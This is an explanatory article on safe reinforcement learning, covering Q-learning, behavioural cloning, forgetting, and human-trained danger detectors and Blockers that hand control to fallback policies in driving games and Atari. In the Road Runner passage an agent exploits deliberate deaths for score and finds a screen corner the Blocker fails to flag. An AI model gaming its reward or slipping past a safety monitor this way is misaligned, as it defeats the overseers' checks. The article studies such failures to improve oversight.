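# Learning safe fallback policies from human intervention in reinforcement learning

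## Why learning by trial and error needs a fallback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting. Each action receives a numerical score, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. This is attractive because nobody has to specify the right actions in advance, but the agent finds out which actions are wrong by taking them. Wrong actions are harmless in a video game but may cause harm on a road or next to a person on a factory floor.

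One family of methods deals with this by giving the agent a fallback. A learned detector continuously estimates how dangerous the situation is. When the estimated danger is high enough, control passes to a second policy, which engineers have trained on recordings of people doing the task. The agent later learns from what happened while the second policy was in control. This design is roundabout, and the reasons for it lie in what the agent computes.

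### A car that learns to steer

An agent might learn to keep a car in its lane from camera images. The *state* s is the information the agent has at one moment, here the latest images of the road. The *action* a is what it does next: steer left, steer right, or leave the wheel alone. After each action, the agent receives a *reward* r, a number such as +1 if the car is in its lane or −1 if it is not, and enters the next state s′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

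Good driving means collecting reward over time, not just in the next instant, so the agent adds up future rewards, multiplying each by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) set γ to 0.9 in *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, where an agent learned to steer in the racing game Assetto Corsa. The agent went through 3.5 million frames in about four days, or roughly ten a second. At that rate, a crash one second ahead counts about a third as much as a crash now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a crash five seconds ahead counts for almost nothing.

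The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. An agent with correct Q-values has no need to plan. It compares three numbers and takes the action with the largest. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, starts with arbitrary guesses at these numbers and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

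The expression r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current guesses. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old guess, and the step size α sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose the car is near the right-hand verge and its guesses are 2 for steering right and 1 for steering left. It steers right and leaves the road, for a reward of −1, and the best Q-value off the road is −4. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. With α at 0.1, the guess for steering right drops from 2 to 1.34, which is still higher than the guess for steering left, so the car still prefers to steer right after the accident.

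No table can hold a separate entry for every possible camera image, so a neural network with parameters θ estimates the Q-values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network, the deep Q-network or DQN, on seven Atari games. Later versions compute the target with an older copy of the network, whose parameters θ⁻ stay fixed for a while between refreshes, so that the target does not shift at every update:

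y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

This target has a known bias. All the estimates contain errors, and taking the maximum favours whichever action has the most flattering one. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out, if several actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the largest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, where m is the number of actions. For a car with three steering actions that comes to 0.5. Their remedy, Double DQN, splits the maximum into two jobs:

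y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here argmax means "the action with the largest value". The current network picks the next action, and the older copy supplies that action's value. Training then shrinks the squared difference between y and Q(s, a; θ). Because the older copy comes from the same network, picking the action and valuing it are not fully separate, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial.

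The samples for these updates come from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′) from which the algorithm draws at random. Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for using one. Each transition can serve many updates, so the network can learn more from a single crash than the arithmetic above suggests. Random draws also break up runs of near-identical frames, such as those from a long straight road. If the network currently tends to steer left, new data come mostly from the left side of the road, and a network that trains on those alone can get stuck. Mixing in older transitions weakens this feedback loop. Once the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the oldest. The Atari agents kept the last million frames, while Hilleli and El-Yaniv kept 5,000, a little over eight minutes of driving.

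### Learning from someone else's driving

A replay buffer is full of actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *behaviour policy*, which generates the data, from the *target policy*, which training improves. In on-policy learning the two are the same, and the algorithm discards its samples after each round of updates because they came from a policy that has since changed. In off-policy learning they may differ. Q-learning is off-policy because its target depends on the best next action, whichever policy chose the last one. This matters for a car with a fallback because the fallback generates all the data while it steers. A plain on-policy learner can't properly use those data, but Q-learning can add them to the replay buffer with the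 rest.

A more direct way to learn from a human driver is to copy her. In *behavioural cloning*, someone records a person's camera images and steering (a *demonstration*), and a network learns to predict the steering from the image. Training needs no reward signal and causes no accidents. But when the network drives, a small error can take the car half a metre towards the verge, where the images look unlike any in the recordings because the person never drifted there. The network is then more likely to make another error, which will probably be larger.

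Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps, compared with Tε if errors did not lead to further errors. For a car that makes ten decisions a second for a minute (T = 600), with ε = 0.001, the bound is 360 errors instead of 0.6. More demonstrations of good driving do not necessarily help. When Ross and colleagues cloned a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Once the expert labelled the situations the learner had got into, the kart stopped falling off within 15 rounds of training.

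The quadratic bound applies to discrete actions such as left, right and nothing, and even there *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which a different training loss removes the dependence on T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as turning a real steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system under control is stable. It also finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible states prevent this exponential growth, which fits what happened to the kart.

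### An accident first, and perhaps again later

Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning that it learns from the transitions it has experienced and builds no model of how the world responds to actions. The network can represent the fact that steering right from a given position ends in a ditch only as a low Q-value, and nothing pushes that value down until the agent has trained on a transition with a ditch in it, or something much like one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a general limit of this approach, which is that a model-free agent without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Exploration adds to the danger, because the agent must sometimes act at random to discover anything new. The Assetto Corsa agent did so on 5% of its steps, which at ten frames a second means a random steering choice about every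 two seconds.

Each of the obvious ways to prevent accidents during learning has a flaw. The car could train in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues point out that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and accidents matter most in tasks involving people. It could start from a policy cloned from a human driver, but the clone deviates from the driver's behaviour, and later reinforcement learning can bring back dangerous behaviour that the clone did not have. A large penalty for crashing does not prevent the first crash.

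A car that learns by trial and error may still drive into a ditch after a hundred crashes there. In a table of Q-values, the entry for the ditch would change only when the car went back there. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update about ordinary driving can also shift the value of the ditch. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated the problem with a small game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hillside at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right below a certain threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned a good policy,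 but as training continued it began to move right from every position and went over the edge. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a perfect policy never drops the pole, yet the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Lipton and colleagues argue that once an agent stops crashing, it records no new crashes, the old ones drop out of the buffer, and nothing then keeps the Q-values for those states low. With the steering agent's 5,000-frame buffer, a crash would be gone in about eight minutes. A bigger penalty does not help because it is lost along with the transitions that recorded it. Keeping every transition would not solve the problem either, since crashes would shrink to a vanishing share of the samples.

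These were toy problems, and the network had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Missing data may also not be the full explanation, because the agent did no better than an ordinary DQN when Lipton and colleagues drew catastrophes from memory more often than random sampling would. Still, the same pattern appeared in the game Pong, where Saunders and colleagues had a person block every attempt to enter a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. They then stopped blocking and left only a penalty, larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Entries became rare, but their rate levelled off above zero. That agent used A3C, an algorithm without a replay buffer, and the researchers attribute the relapses to forgetting.

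Newer experiments show how closely forgetting can follow the contents of the buffer. Nolle and colleagues trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and Drama, which learns a model of its environment, forgot the first layout soon after training moved to the second. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of a million transitions, retained it until about step 1.25 million, shortly after the buffer had filled and begun overwriting data from the first layout. When the researchers shuffled the layouts together, all three algorithms did about as well as they had on each layout alone, so the networks had enough capacity to learn all four. A parking layout is only a partial analogy for a rare accident. It is also unclear whether a huge buffer would solve the problem, since *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that forgetting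 in Q-learning is high and unstable with small buffers, but that intermediate sizes give the best results.

### The loop with a fallback

In both cases, what the car learns about danger depends on its own accidents, mostly recent ones. A fallback keeps that knowledge in a separate network, which learns from a person's judgement and does not change when the Q-values do. The person can often see that a car is heading for the ditch before it gets there.

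The car now has two policies, the *task policy*, which is being trained, and the *safe policy*, a fallback that is often a behavioural clone of a human driver. A clone too unreliable for an hour's drive may be good enough for two seconds, since with T at 20 and ε still at one in a thousand, the bound on its errors is 0.4. However, that bound assumes states like those in the demonstrations, and a fallback starts acting when something has already gone wrong. The *detector* decides which policy may act, and the detector and safe policy together form the *safety module*. An *intervention* is any replacement of the task policy's action, by the safety module or by a person, and a *takeover* is an unbroken run of steps under the control of either. Robots still use this arrangement. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned agent decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, and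 keeps a human operator as a backstop.

On every step, the car goes through the following loop.

1. The task policy computes a *proposed action* from the current state, for instance "steer right".
2. The detector judges the situation. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's car it scores the state alone, from −1 for the riskiest to 1 for the safest, and compares the score with a threshold. The detector of Saunders and colleagues judges the state and the proposed action together.
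3. One of the two policies acts. If the detector finds no danger, the *executed action* is the proposed one. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action, and it keeps control until the car is out of danger.
4. The replay buffer stores the transition, whichever policy acted. As *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes the Assetto Corsa design, the safe policy's data join the buffer of the Double DQN learner. During a takeover the proposed and executed actions can differ, so the designer has to decide which of them to record, and with what reward.
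5. The learning algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer, computes the Double DQN targets and moves the task policy's Q-values towards them.

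## The steering agent that joined a safety classifier, a safe policy and Q-learning

Hilleli and El-Yaniv, two computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, ran this loop in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game whose internals they could not access. Their agent saw only the picture on the screen, whereas a research simulator can provide the car's distance from the roadside and its angle to the road. The agent also had to learn in real time, about a hundred times more slowly than an Atari agent can train, while a research simulator can run far faster. These limits made the game a rough stand-in for a physical car, where training also has to happen in real time.

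Trial and error is slow under these conditions, so before starting Q-learning, the agent copied a human driver and then learned from a person's labels to recognize good driving and danger. Hilleli and El-Yaniv believed that nobody had combined all these components before. The closest work they knew of was by Taylor, Suay and Chernova, who in 2011 used demonstrations to start reinforcement learning in simulated robot soccer, and by Daniel and colleagues, who in 2014 used a learned reward to teach a robot arm to grasp.

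The car was a Lotus Elise on an empty road. A simple hand-written controller read the speed off the screen and held it at 50 km/h, so the agent only had to steer, by pressing the left key, the right key or neither. At each step it received two colour images taken half a second apart and shrunk to 192 by 144 pixels. The researchers blacked out the speedometer so the agent could not use it.

### Copying a driver who was racing

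A person played the game for about two hours on three tracks while a script saved the screen and the pressed key every tenth of a second. This gave about 70,000 pairs of state and action. The driver went as fast as she could, ignored the lane markings and tried to avoid accidents. A neural network with four convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers then learned to output a probability for each of the three actions. Training minimised the average of

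−log P(a | s)

over the recorded pairs, where P(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the key the person actually pressed. A probability of 0.9 costs the network 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs it 2.3.

The resulting clone supplied starting parameters for the task policy and for the network that would compute the rewards, and it also served as the safe policy. A safe policy must be able to get out of trouble, which two hours of competent driving may not teach. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) addressed this in an earlier version of the work, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks using Strong and Weak Human Supervision*. They let a first clone drive by itself, had a person label about 50,000 of the states it reached with the right action, and trained a new clone on both the original driving data and these labelled states. Ross and colleagues used the same remedy to keep their kart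 on its track. The 2018 paper mentions only the two hours of human driving, so it is unclear whether its safe policy was trained on any such states.

The earlier version also reports that the clone drove much better on the tracks it had trained on than on new ones, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv attribute to overfitting. The reinforcement learning used Black Cat County, one of the three training tracks, so the safe policy only had to drive on a track it had trained on.

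### A reward for keeping to one lane

The agent had to stay in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road. The demonstrations did not show this, and two of the three tracks had no lane markings. A person labelled about 30,000 frames, roughly an hour of driving, with 1 if the car was in the target lane and −1 if it was anywhere else. A *reward network* R learned to predict the labels from the image by minimising the average of (label − R(s))². It was right on 97% of the frames held out for validation, which made up 20% of the samples. The researchers do not say how they split the frames. The 97% may overstate the network's accuracy if neighbouring frames, which are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, ended up in both the training and validation sets.

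Hilleli and El-Yaniv regard this stage as the main strength of their method, because the person only has to recognise good driving, not drive well themselves. But the labels have to be good enough. A second reward network, trained on a fifth of the data, reached 66% accuracy, and an agent that learned from its scores did worse than one that learned from the full network's.

The clone was poor at lane-keeping, with an average reward of −0.45. If every frame had scored exactly 1 or −1, that would put it in the right lane a little over a quarter of the time, about as often as a driver who chose among the four lanes at random. The final agent scored higher, but the researchers concede that the comparison is not quite like for like, because the clone had not been trained to stay in a lane. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the agent had learned to maximise scores from the same network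 that was used to evaluate it. Finding images that the network wrongly scored highly would therefore have raised the agent's average reward.

All of the agent's reward came from this network, so the agent was discouraged from crashing only because a crashed car is not in its lane. A frame spent against a barrier received about the same reward as a frame spent in the wrong lane. Hilleli and El-Yaniv considered training a single network on graded rewards, with extremely low values for dangerous states. They decided against it because the person was labelling in real time and found yes-or-no labels easier to give.

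### Driving badly on purpose

A separate network, the *safety network* S, served as the danger detector. It had the same architecture as the reward network and learned in the same way. To collect examples, a person drove the car, deliberately alternating between driving safely and driving at the edge of the road, sometimes going over it. Frames in which the car was on the road and facing the right way were labeled 1, and all others were labeled −1. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained the network until a statistical test showed that it was accurate on test data, but they do not report the accuracy or the number of frames.

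Driving badly on purpose is an efficient way to collect these data, because ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments. Bad driving does no harm in a game, but with a physical car, someone would have to drive off the road repeatedly. Avoiding this is one advantage of taking labels from a person's vetoes, as Saunders and colleagues did.

The labels describe where the car is now, so a car that faces the right way but is drifting towards the verge counts as safe until it gets there. The two input images show how the car is moving, so the network could in principle have learned to predict where the car was heading, but the labels did not reward this. At 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres a second, and each key press came about 70 milliseconds after the image that prompted it, so a detector that recognises the verge only when the car reaches it leaves little room to recover.

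During reinforcement learning, the detector's score decided who drove:

driving policy = safe policy, if S(s) < threshold
driving policy = task policy, if S(s) > threshold

The rule does not depend on the proposed action, so the safe policy takes over when the car is close to the edge even if the task policy is already steering back towards the middle. The rule also has no memory, so control returns to the task policy as soon as the score rises above the threshold again. Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not report the threshold's value or what happened at other values.

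The clone was a convenient choice of safe policy because it already existed, but it was also an odd one. It had learned from someone who was racing and, unlike the task policy, did not try to keep to the lane. It also could not brake, because it had no control over speed. The researchers say that the choice suited their application but may well not be the best in general. For a physical car, they suggest a fixed sequence of actions that brings it to a complete stop, after which a human driver or another automatic system takes over.

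### From the clone to Q-learning

A clone cannot serve directly as a Q-network because its three outputs are probabilities, while Q-values can range from −10 to 10, given rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Hilleli and El-Yaniv therefore copied every layer of the clone into the Q-network except the last, which they initialized randomly. During a warm-up period, the clone drove while they updated only the Q-network's final two layers. The network learned what rewards follow when the clone is driving, and the convolutional layers, which could already detect features of the road, stayed unchanged. After that, the Q-network drove, and training could change all its parameters.

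An agent that starts this way may drive differently from the clone, because it takes the action with the highest estimated value and has had little chance to learn the value of actions the clone seldom took. This may help explain why it crashed so often from the beginning (see the accident counts below).

Double DQN then trained the network for 3.5 million frames, with the exploration rate and the small replay buffer described earlier.

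### The accident count

Hilleli and El-Yaniv compared an agent that started from random parameters, one that started from the clone, and one that started from the clone and also had the safety module. They report the average number of accidents per epoch of 15,000 frames (25 minutes at ten frames a second). The last column is the sum of each average multiplied by the number of epochs it covers (3, 9, 27 and 81).

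| Agent | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 | Total, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 | about 6,460 |
| Cloned start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | about 6,230 |
| Cloned start and safety module | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 | about 3,420 |

Starting from the clone prevented about 500 accidents in the first 12 epochs. From epoch 39 onwards, however, this agent crashed slightly more often than the agent that had started from nothing, and so lost more than half of that advantage. Over the whole period, starting from the clone reduced accidents by less than 4%.

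Adding the safety module to the cloned start reduced accidents by 45% overall, with a reduction of about 30% in the first 12 epochs and about 47% afterwards. These results do not support Hilleli and El-Yaniv's statement that the module prevented accidents mostly in the early part of training. The early reduction is large only in comparison with the random start, and most of that difference comes from the cloned parameters.

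Training with the module was still not safe. The car had 3,420 accidents over the 120 epochs, or about 50 hours of driving, which is more than one a minute. Even in the last and best of the four periods, it crashed about once every 64 seconds. The agents improved within that period, and in the final epochs both agents with a cloned start could complete tracks without an accident. The researchers do not explain why the 120 epochs contain only 1.8 million frames, about half of the 3.5 million they give for training.

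The game did not report accidents, so the researchers counted one whenever the speed changed by more than a set amount between two consecutive readings. With the speed held at 50 km/h, a sudden drop is a reasonable sign of a collision. This measure does not distinguish a scrape from a head-on crash, and it misses a car that rolls onto the grass without hitting anything, although that counts as unsafe under the detector's labels. The count does not depend on the detector, so it is better evidence than the takeover curve, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv also present. That curve shows that the share of frames under the safe policy's control fell as training went on, and they take this as a sign that the agent was getting into danger less often. It probably was, but the curve includes only danger that the detector flagged.

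### How much the module explains

Each row of the table appears to come from a single run, perhaps because a full run took about four days. The averages are over epochs, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv mention no repeated runs and give no error bars. On this evidence, the 4% difference between the cloned and random starts is too small to mean much. The module's advantage is more credible because it is large and appears in all four periods, although four periods of one run are much weaker evidence than four runs. Another experiment gives some support, since an agent with a random start earned more reward with the module than without it, but the researchers give no accident count for that pair.

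A more awkward gap is that the table has no row for the clone driving alone. The clone drives whenever the detector fires. If the clone crashes less often than a half-trained task policy, letting it drive part of the time will cut accidents even if the detector fires at the wrong times. A useful control would have been to hand over to the clone at random moments for the same share of frames.

It would also help to know which policy was driving when the remaining 3,420 accidents happened, because the possible faults need different fixes. If it was usually the task policy, the detector had missed the danger, and better labels or a higher threshold might have prevented many of the crashes. If it was usually the clone, it was either bad at recovering or got control too late for any driver to recover.

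Hilleli and El-Yaniv also claim that the module made the agent learn faster. Throughout training, the agent's average reward and average Q-value stayed above those of the agent without the module. One plausible reason is that a takeover returns the car to the road, where the agent can learn about lane-keeping, while a crash can leave the car stuck until the game restarts. But the module was switched on during training, so these results show that the task policy and the module together did better than the task policy alone. Testing whether the task policy itself had improved would require switching the module off and counting accidents again, and the researchers do not report such a test.

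All these results come from very forgiving driving conditions. There was no traffic, the speed was moderate and constant, and the detector and the clone were both tested on the track where they had trained. In 2018, Hilleli and El-Yaniv called it a major open question whether the method could train a physical robot without a realistic simulator. In the earlier version, they had said they believed it could.

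### What went into the buffer

According to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, the main advantage of the Assetto Corsa design is that the agent also learns from the safe policy's transitions in its replay buffer. The agent probably did learn from them, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv don't say so in either the 2016 or the 2018 version of their paper. They write that the learner drew its samples (s, a, r, s′) from a buffer of the 5,000 most recent frames. Taken literally, that includes frames from takeovers, and Double DQN can use them because it is off-policy. The 2018 paper refers readers to its supplement only for the network's architecture, pictures of the tracks and video.

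It is also unclear which action the buffer recorded during a takeover. Suppose the car is at the right-hand verge, the task policy proposes steering right, and the safe policy steers left and keeps the car on the road. If the buffer stores "left", the Q-network learns that steering left from the verge works, but learns nothing directly about steering right. If the buffer stores "right", the network learns that steering right ends well, which is false. Q-learning usually stores the executed action, "left", and Hilleli and El-Yaniv define their samples in the usual way.

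No experiment compared an agent that learned from the takeover frames with one that discarded them. The module's 45% reduction in accidents therefore combines the effect of the takeovers themselves with the effect of whatever the task policy learned from them.

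## Training a classifier on what a person blocks

The steering agent's detector learned to recognize danger from examples in which a person deliberately drove off the road. Saunders and colleagues instead took their labels from a person who watched the learner and stopped it when necessary, a method they called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL).

At first, the person checks every step. She sees the current state s and the proposed action a, and lets the action through unless it is catastrophic. If it is, she sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward. The researchers log every pair (s, a) with a label y, which is 1 if she blocked the action and 0 otherwise. After a few hours, they pause the environment and train a safety classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict the labels. The Blocker then takes over from the person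 and checks every action for the rest of training, with its parameters fixed.

Nobody has to define danger in advance, because a catastrophic action is one that the person would not accept at any point in training, even the first minute. The person would let a learner drive too slowly, for example, but not hit a pedestrian. The labels apply to pairs of state and action, so the Blocker can stop a turn towards the verge while allowing a turn away from it, which the steering agent's safety network could not do.

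The Blocker was a convolutional network that received the proposed action and a larger, coloured version of the agent's image. It estimated the probability p that the person would block the action, and training minimised the cross-entropy

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

which is large when the network is confident and wrong. The Blocker then stopped every action for which p was above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted almost no missed catastrophes and accepted false alarms in exchange. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

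### Three Atari games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers declared certain outcomes forbidden.

| Game | Catastrophe | Learner | What happens to a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | A3C | "Up" replaces it | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | The same move without firing replaces it | No catastrophes |
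| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | A3C | The agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. A player can avert all three catastrophes at the last moment, so the fallback could be a one-line rule instead of a trained safe policy. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, whereas a lost point may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier.

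Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. The researchers also ran Space Invaders and Road Runner with the penalty but no blocking, and, as in Pong, the catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero. In the plots Saunders and colleagues published in 2018, the axis for this penalty-only baseline's total ends at 80 catastrophes in Pong and 180,000 in Space Invaders. The Space Invaders baseline was at a disadvantage because its algorithm clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for a single successful shot.

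The Blocker also helped the researchers investigate the relapses in Pong, because they could count how often a trained agent proposed a forbidden move while still preventing it. The agent proposed one about once every 100 episodes. When they made it always choose its top-rated action, the rate rose to about 8 per 100 episodes, which rules out random exploration as the cause. The rate fell to 0.3 per 100 when they switched off learning, and to zero when they made both changes. The low rates without learning may be partly due to when they switched it off, because the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten during training. That variation is also a reason to keep the Blocker on permanently.

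A fixed Blocker can also protect agents other than the one it was trained on. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by a Double DQN agent, by A3C agents with different networks, and by an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why Road Runner did not reach zero

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Reinforcement-learning agents tend to learn that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the harder Level 2. The Blocker therefore had to prevent deaths that raised the agent's score.

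An early Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the Blocker did not block this. Deaths averaged 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the corner looked too different from the training images for the network to recognise the danger.

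Their fix suggests that mislabelled training data was another cause. They spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001. They don't mention adding new frames. If they added none, mislabelling probably explains much of the failure, although the agent may just not have found the same trick again. Even at the lower rate, the agent would die about 1,600 times over 16 million frames. The 2018 conference version omits Road Runner and reports only the two games in which HIRL prevented every catastrophe.

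### What the labels cost

The researchers estimate the person's working time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to go through for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, labeling would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds by the formula. That is about 110 days without a break, or roughly a year of eight-hour shifts. A more competent agent takes longer to label because it rarely does anything wrong. The estimate also takes N as given, and 120 examples were enough only because the catastrophe was so simple: the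 paddle getting too close to the bottom of the screen.

Labelling still took much less time than watching all of training. Saunders and colleagues report that in Space Invaders a person labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours and would have needed 125 hours to oversee all 5 million. These figures are consistent only if each label covers four frames, which was the agent's frame skip. At one frame per label, the full job would have taken 500 hours.

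The most direct way to save time is to lower ρ by bringing the agent close to danger. The Space Invaders agent started on the left, and once the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed there and rarely went near the other two. Collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the centre and on the right. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) started simulated robots near obstacles some of the time. They also withheld the penalty for collisions during labelling so that the robots would not learn to avoid them too soon. At about 0.1 seconds per label, labelling took three hours for simple tasks and five for a four-legged walker. With a physical robot, the same approach would require the person to react in time more often.

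Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the number of labels by starting with model-based learning. Their agents moved around two small grids, one with fire to avoid and one with water. For 50 episodes, an agent moved at random while a network learned to predict the next state and reward. For another 150, the agent planned with this model, comparing the predicted results of many random action sequences and taking the first action of the best one. A model-free learner then started from a policy based on the successful runs and trained for 1,000 more episodes. A person blocked actions only during the first 25 episodes, or 1,000 steps at most, before a Blocker took over.

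With 1,000 steps of labels, this Blocker matched the person on 89% of held-out decisions in the water grid, compared with 78% for a Blocker trained on a model-free agent's behaviour. The full system had 22 catastrophes there, and a model-free learner with a Blocker had 157. In the fire grid, the counts were 7 and 54. Much of the improvement came from the model-based start, which reduced catastrophes in the water grid from 188 to 100 without any Blocker. It is less clear that the model improved the labels. On the published schedule, the agent was still moving randomly during the person's 25 episodes, so the labels may have been better because they covered a greater variety of states. Prakash and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to the model-free agent exploring less randomly. They report human work in steps, not hours, and the grids were tiny.

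### Comparing the learner with a reference driver

A detector can also get its labels from disagreement with a competent driver. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this in TORCS, a racing simulator, with a method called SafeDAgger. The learner is a network π that imitates a reference policy π*. A state s counts as unsafe if

(π(s) − π*(s))² > 0.0025

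where both outputs are steering angles on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner is thus unsafe wherever it differs from the reference by more than 0.05. About a fifth of the initial examples met this condition. Zhang and Cho trained a detector to predict the label from the learner's own image features, so that it did not need the reference's answer while driving. Whenever the detector fired, the reference policy drove.

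In each round of training, the car drove under this arrangement, the reference labelled the states that the detector had flagged, and both the learner and the detector trained on the enlarged dataset. Before the first round, the learner could not drive well alone, but it completed every lap on three unfamiliar tracks with the reference in control for 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the learner completed every lap alone.

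These labels can be collected without accidents or vetoes, but they measure how closely the policy imitates the reference driver rather than how dangerous its actions are. Two drivers may both be safe passing an obstacle on different sides, while near a cliff a steering difference of less than 0.05 could be fatal. Zhang and Cho also ignored disagreements about braking. Their reference driver was a hand-written program that knew the exact positions and speeds of the other cars, so the results are little evidence of how well labels from a human driver would work. A person would have to supply a precise steering angle for every flagged state, which is harder than judging whether an action is acceptable.

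Robot systems from 2026 get labels from human takeovers, without a separate annotation step. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two operators supervised twelve robots, and one of them watched from the floor and pressed a key when a robot needed help. The camera image at that moment became a positive example, and images from undisturbed operation became negative ones. A vision-language model with about two billion parameters learned to predict takeovers from these examples. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) labels every step under human control 1 and all other steps 0, and its classifier receives the proposed action as well as the observation. Labelling steps this way takes little effort but is imprecise, because an operator may keep control for some time after the danger has passed.

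The start of a takeover is also an imprecise marker of when the danger began, because people react late. *ValueFormer* (2026) starts the unsafe label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and discards the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous. Only 20% of its training frames have labels derived from interventions, and these labels are noisier than manual ones.

The timing of an intervention matters most when a machine cannot stop quickly. Xu and colleagues tested their version of HIRL on two simulated pucks, one that could stop in a single step and one that needed about 13 steps from full speed. HIRL kept the first puck out of the forbidden area but not the second, partly because the labels marked only the obstacle itself as unsafe. Protecting the second puck would have required a person to intervene well before it reached the obstacle, or a detector that predicts unsafe states in advance.

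### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Suppose an agent takes a million steps and one in a thousand is dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous steps | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Safe steps | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The detector misses 10 dangers. It raises 10,980 alarms, of which 990 (about 9%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

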